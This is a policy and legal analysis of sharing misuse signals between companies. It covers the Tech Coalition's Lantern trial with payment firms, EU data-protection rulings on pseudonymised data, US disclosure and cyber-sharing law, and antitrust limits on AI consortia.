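People who sell abuse material or blackmail children for money need a way to get paid, so the Tech Coalition began a trial with financial companies in August 2024. Western Union and Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, took part first, and PayPal joined later. Meta, Snap and the file-hosting company Mega supplied the signals.

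The trial ran until mid-2025. The Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern* reports that the technology companies shared 1,935 signals, which helped start 108 investigations, or about one for every 18. Some investigations led to reports to the US government, while others were still open when the Tech Coalition published the results. It didn't disclose how many investigations found abuse or how many cleared the customer.

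The financial companies used a separate database and could not see the rest of Lantern's signals. Technology companies could share a signal with them only after confirming that a case involved money. The financial companies could receive signals but not contribute any, which kept their other customers' transactions out of Lantern.

Signals worked best when they included the date and amount of a confirmed payment. Sharing these details is fairly private, because the payment company already has a record of the transaction and mainly learns why it is suspicious. But payment companies, like technology companies, often needed more context before they could act.

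BSR reviewed the arrangement after the trial and stressed that people need financial services to exercise many other rights. Wrongly losing a social media account may cut a person off from friends, but without a payment account they may be unable to receive wages or pay rent. BSR also examined the suspicious activity reports that financial companies file with the authorities, since a mistaken signal could lead to one.

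The Tech Coalition made the arrangement permanent for US companies and later opened it to financial institutions in any country, still on a receive-only basis. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern expands to financial institutions worldwide*, the group assesses each applicant individually and is starting with services that let people pay one another directly. The signals these institutions receive can include usernames and payment identifiers.

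## Privacy, competition and disclosure law

In the EU, a hashed email address is usually personal data for any provider that can use it to recognise someone, so hashing does not exempt a consortium from privacy law. US law restricts companies less when they share account details with each other than when they share messages, though it may not cover AI chats at all. The main US statute protecting companies that share threat information covers cyberattacks, not misuse in general, and expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Antitrust law also limits what competitors may do with shared signals.

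### When a code counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to American providers that offer services to people in the EU. It defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The difficult cases involve *pseudonymised data*, in which codes replace direct identifiers but someone with additional information can still link the data to a person.

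In January 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted guidelines on pseudonymised data. The guidelines treated such data as personal whenever additional information could connect it to an individual, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). Under this approach, Provider A's list of codes might be personal data even for a recipient who could not reverse the codes.

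The EU's highest court took a narrower view that September in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should be compensated. It sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the people who wrote them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for everyone, according to its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). If pseudonymisation effectively prevents a recipient from identifying the people concerned, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the Single Resolution Board still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data for the Board when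 it collected them. The court also held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, which would presumably apply to many prompts.

The case was about the privacy regulation for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report (2025) explained that the findings apply equally to the GDPR because both laws define personal data in essentially the same way.

The EDPB responded with draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, a company can identify someone without knowing their name if it can distinguish that person from others and treat them differently. In one example, several websites send an advertising company codes derived from their visitors' devices. The advertising company uses the codes to follow each visitor from site to site and choose advertisements, so the codes are personal data for it as well as for the websites. A consortium would use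 hashed email addresses in much the same way, but the result might be a closed account rather than an advertisement.

The table applies the draft's tests to the signals a consortium might use. Its answers are inferences from the draft, since the Court of Justice has not ruled on such a consortium.

| What Provider B receives | Is it personal data for Provider B? |
|---|---|
| A hashed email address that matches a customer | Yes, because Provider B can now single out that customer |
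| Hashed email addresses that match no customer | Usually, because Provider B could recover many of them by guessing |
| Encrypted entries from private set intersection that match no customer | Possibly not, if Provider B has no realistic way to get the other key |
| The hash of a malicious program | Usually not, unless providers use it to find and act against whoever uploaded it |
| The perceptual hash of a portrait | Unclear, because it depends on whether Provider B could connect the code to a person |

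Data counts as anonymous only if the chance of identifying someone is insignificant, given the cost, time and available technology. A company can't rely on its own lack of skill if it could easily hire someone to do the work. This matters for hashed email addresses, which are easy to reverse. The EDPB also warns against assuming that a recipient has no motive to identify people, since motives are hard to prove and can change.

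A consortium's members can sign an agreement not to reverse the hashes, but this helps only a little and can't turn a list of weak hashes into anonymous data. The EDPB generally assumes that people will obey a law against identifying someone, unless there is evidence that they won't. It doesn't assume the same of contracts, which the parties can change or ignore, so contract terms should only complement technical protection.

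Passing the data on can also change its status. Under the draft, if an outside organisation holds codes that it can't connect to anyone but is likely to send them to a provider that can, the codes are personal data for both of them. A linkage unit, the organisation that compares Bloom filters, must also treat the filters as personal data if it works on the providers' instructions. This applies even if it doesn't have the key, because the providers can identify the people behind the filters. If a list mixes anonymous entries with personal ones, the whole list counts as personal data unless its holder handles the two separately.

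These guidelines are still a draft, which the board adopted in July 2026 for public consultation. The court's central finding, that the answer can depend on who holds the data, is settled, but how it applies to private set intersection or the newer encodings is still open.

#### A proposed change to the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a more permissive definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. EU privacy regulators objected. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition and add an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation.

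An earlier working paper from the Council of the EU, which represents EU governments, proposed that the EDPB issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively stops other companies from identifying someone. Such an opinion could give a consortium a much clearer test. But the European Parliament had not settled its position when the governments announced theirs, and the two still had to negotiate, so the old definition remains in force.

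#### The American position on hashing

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The FTC can act when a company treats consumers unfairly or deceives them. Its staff wrote in 2024 that data is anonymous only if nobody can ever associate it with a person again. Taken literally, this is stricter than the EU test, which allows an insignificant risk of re-identification.

The FTC applied similar reasoning in 2015 to Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers by their phones' hardware addresses. Nomi hashed each address before storing it, but could still use the hash to recognise the same phone. The 2024 post gives the staff's view of how companies describe their data, and doesn't forbid them to share hashes. The risk is greatest for a provider that promises never to share personal information and then sends its customers' hashed email addresses to a consortium.

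### Grounds for sharing in the EU

A consortium can share personal data under the GDPR if it has a legal basis. Consent is impractical because a scammer would refuse or withdraw it. The most likely basis is *legitimate interests*, which applies if the provider or a third party has a lawful interest in the sharing, the sharing is necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

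The GDPR names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, which helps a consortium looking for romance scammers. It is less clear whether preventing other misuse qualifies. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a commercial company can't normally claim a legitimate interest in passing data to the police to fight crime, because this is unrelated to its business. Keeping a known abuser off an AI service is closer to a provider's business, but the ruling makes it risky to rely on a general interest in preventing crime.

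**Necessity** makes the choice of matching method legally important, because sharing is not necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the aim just as effectively. When cryptographic matching was slow, a provider could reasonably argue that it had to send a plain list. That argument is weaker now that exact cryptographic matching is fast. Checking new accounts against a short list of banned ones is also much easier to justify than giving a linkage unit records of every customer.

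Companies need more than a legitimate interest to process some kinds of personal data. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, religion, political opinions and sex life, which people often put in prompts. Companies may also process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.

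A consortium's list might well count as data about offences, since calling someone a fraudster accuses them of a crime. It is less clear whether a company's own suspicion is enough to trigger the rule, and countries handle this differently. In the Netherlands, companies generally need a licence from the privacy regulator to share a blacklist that contains criminal data. British law, which still closely follows the GDPR, expressly includes alleged offences but has an exception for sharing through anti-fraud organisations. If an account was used for a jailbreak, recording only that it "broke the terms of service" might avoid the problem. That label probably wouldn't help if everyone in the consortium understood it to mean fraud.

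#### Notice and correction

When Provider A collects users' data, it has to tell them who will receive it, or at least what kinds of recipients there will be. *EDPS v SRB* confirms that replacing names with codes doesn't remove this duty. Provider B must also normally tell a person within a month that it has received data about them. It can withhold this notice if giving it would seriously impair the purpose of the sharing, as it might during an investigation. That exception is much harder to defend once Provider B has closed the account and the person knows that something is wrong.

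People can ask a company for a copy of their data, and in 2023 the Court of Justice held in a case against the Austrian postal service that they can normally find out exactly which companies received it. They can also have false data corrected, and the company must then tell every recipient about the correction unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This would close a gap in the shared databases, where a user who wins an appeal at one company has no formal way to get the shared entry removed, though the user would still have to find out that the entry exists.

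The law also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that an automatically generated credit score was itself such a decision if lenders relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a consortium that automatically labels accounts as abusive, if its members almost always ban those accounts. Losing a payment account would probably be a significant enough effect, while losing access to a chatbot might not, unless the person needed it for work.

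### What US law says about prompts and account records

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what communication and online storage services may disclose about their users. It treats the contents of messages differently from account records, such as names, email addresses and network addresses.

| | Disclosure to another company | Voluntary disclosure to a government body |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of messages | Prohibited unless an exception applies, such as the user's consent | Prohibited unless an exception applies, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life |
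| Account records | Allowed | Prohibited unless an exception applies |

The Act restricts sharing these signals in nearly the reverse order of how much they reveal about a person. Provider A could give Provider B a banned user's email address without breaking the Act, but might need the user's consent to share one harmless prompt. Congress was mainly worried about the government obtaining people's records, and in 1986 few companies had any reason to exchange them on this scale.

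One exception lets a service disclose contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property. A provider could perhaps use it to share prompts from a distillation campaign, but it fits a romance scam less well, because the victim rather than the provider loses money. The emergency exception wouldn't permit sharing with another AI company, since it allows disclosure only to the government.

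It is unclear whether the Act covers AI chats. The argument for coverage is that the Act applies to companies that store or process data for the public, and chatbot providers do both. Someone who asks a model to translate a private letter is using it much as a business in the 1980s used a remote computer.

One main argument against applying the Act to AI providers is that it protects messages a service carries or keeps for its users, whereas a person who types a prompt may be communicating with the provider itself. In 2005, a federal court dismissed a claim under the Act against JetBlue, which had given passengers' data to a defence contractor. The court reasoned that selling tickets through a website didn't make the airline a communications service. The other main argument is that the Act's rules for remote processing cover only data that the company isn't authorised to access for other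 purposes, and many AI providers reserve the right to train on chats.

Legal protection could differ between products. A business that pays to process its customers' documents, under a contract that forbids training on them, has a stronger claim than someone using a free chatbot that trains on conversations. A feature that lets several people chat with one another would also look more like an ordinary messaging service.

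It is also unclear whether a hash counts as contents or as a record, because the Act defines contents broadly enough to include information about a message's meaning. This matters most for embeddings. Attackers can sometimes recover a prompt from its embedding, so a provider would be unwise to assume that an embedding is only a record.

If the Act doesn't apply, a provider has more freedom under federal law but is still bound by its contracts, its privacy policy and any state privacy laws.

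### The law on sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies much stronger protection when they share cyber-threat indicators. A company may share an indicator with another company or the government even if another law, such as the Stored Communications Act, would forbid it, and it cannot be sued for sharing that follows the Act's rules. The duty to remove personal information first is fairly weak, because it covers only information the company knows is not directly related to the threat.

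The Act was in force on 5 December 2026, but a short-term funding package had extended it only until 11 December, as DiMolfetta reported in September in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). It had already lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). If it lapses again, sharing done while it was in force will stay protected, but new sharing won't be.

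Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, November 2026). They hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) described a standoff that had lasted more than a year. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026).

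Even a ten-year renewal would leave much AI misuse outside the Act if Congress kept the present definitions. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the data on it. It excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. The table shows how the definition seems to apply to AI misuse.

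| Signal | Does the Act protect sharing it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The address of a server that controls AI-written malware | Yes | It identifies an attack on computer systems |
| A phishing message that tricks people into giving up passwords | Very probably | It shows how an attacker gets around a security control |
| A jailbreak | Uncertain | A model's safeguards may count as a security control, but a jailbreak doesn't always threaten a system or its data |
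| An account used for distillation | Uncertain | False accounts may involve unauthorised access, but the main complaint may be a breach of terms |
| A romance scammer's email address | Probably not | The scam targets a person's money, not a computer system |
| A request for help with a chemical weapon | Probably not | The danger is physical |

The two uncertain rows cover much of what the Frontier Model Forum's members have reportedly shared. A company can't bring a signal under the Act just by calling it a cyber-threat indicator.

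The EU has a similar provision in its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which requires member states to let companies voluntarily exchange information about cyber threats. It has the same basic limitation, since a romance scam isn't an attack on a network. Companies also still have to follow the GDPR.

### Why competitors need care

Antitrust law matters because an AI consortium's members compete for customers. It can penalise them for agreeing to exclude someone and for exchanging business information in ways that weaken competition. In the United States, people harmed by a violation can sue for three times their losses.

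Two old Supreme Court cases show roughly what information competitors may lawfully share. In one of them, cement makers had promised builders enough cement for a specific job at a fixed price. Some builders made the same deal with several suppliers for one job and took the extra cement if the price rose. No supplier could detect this alone, so the makers pooled information about their contracts. In 1925, the Court held that competitors may share facts to protect themselves from fraud. An AI consortium trying to detect a scammer who uses several providers could make nearly the same argument.

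The second case is less favourable to them. In the 1930s, dress designers in the Fashion Originators' Guild agreed not to sell to shops that also sold cheap copies of their designs, and circulated lists of the shops that refused to cooperate. The Supreme Court ruled against the Guild in 1941, holding that its members could not organise a boycott to stop the copying, even if the copying was illegal.

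Three AI companies that jointly shut out a laboratory for copying their models would look much like the guild. However, the guild punished shops that dealt with copyists, while the AI companies would be refusing the alleged copyists themselves, who used false accounts. Courts have also become more willing to consider the reasons for a joint refusal and the group's market power. But the excluded laboratory is a competitor, and the largest AI companies have substantial market power, so the legal risk is much higher than when companies jointly exclude a romance scammer.

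Members can reduce the competition-law risk by sharing only facts and letting each company decide alone how to act on them. Lantern's agreement requires members to decide independently, which also protects users. A rule requiring every member to ban anyone banned by one of them would be the hardest to defend.

European law is similar. In 2006, the Court of Justice ruled on a Spanish register that lenders used to check whether borrowers had repaid other loans. It held that such a register does not normally restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, the register doesn't reveal which lender supplied the information, and all lenders can use it on equal terms. An AI consortium might fail all three conditions. A few companies dominate the market for advanced models, members may want to know who submitted a signal so they can ask for evidence, and the Forum at first shared only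 among its own members.

Private set intersection would limit how much business information members exchange, but it would do nothing about an agreement to exclude people.

In 2014, the US Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because technical details such as malware signatures reveal little about prices or business plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted the exchange of cyber-threat indicators from antitrust law. But the Act expressly does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists, and sharing a long list of banned accounts could come close to both.

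Neither the 2014 statement nor the 2015 exemption clearly covers fraud, weapons or distillation. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Frontier Model Forum has built antitrust safeguards into its arrangement, but warned in May 2026 that legal ambiguity can undermine sharing.

### Laws that require or protect sharing between AI companies

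There appears to be no law in force that requires AI companies to tell one another about misuse, or that specifically protects them when they do. The main AI laws require reports to governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. A scammer moving from one provider to another would rarely count as a reportable incident under either law.

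The Forum argues that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange exposes them to new reporting requirements. The argument is self-interested, since it comes from the companies that would have to report, but it is plausible. A legislature could address the problem by stating that a signal shared in good faith doesn't count as a report.

Of the pending measures, renewal of the 2015 Act affects sharing most directly. It would keep the existing protection for cyber threats, but the law on scams and distillation would remain as uncertain as it is now unless Congress changed the definitions.

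AI companies lack the information-sharing laws that banks have. Since 2001, US financial institutions that notify the Treasury have been able to tell one another about customers they suspect of laundering money or financing terrorism, without being liable for doing so. An EU regulation that mostly applies from July 2027 will let banks and other covered businesses form partnerships to share similar information. Each member must make its own assessment of what it receives before acting against a customer.
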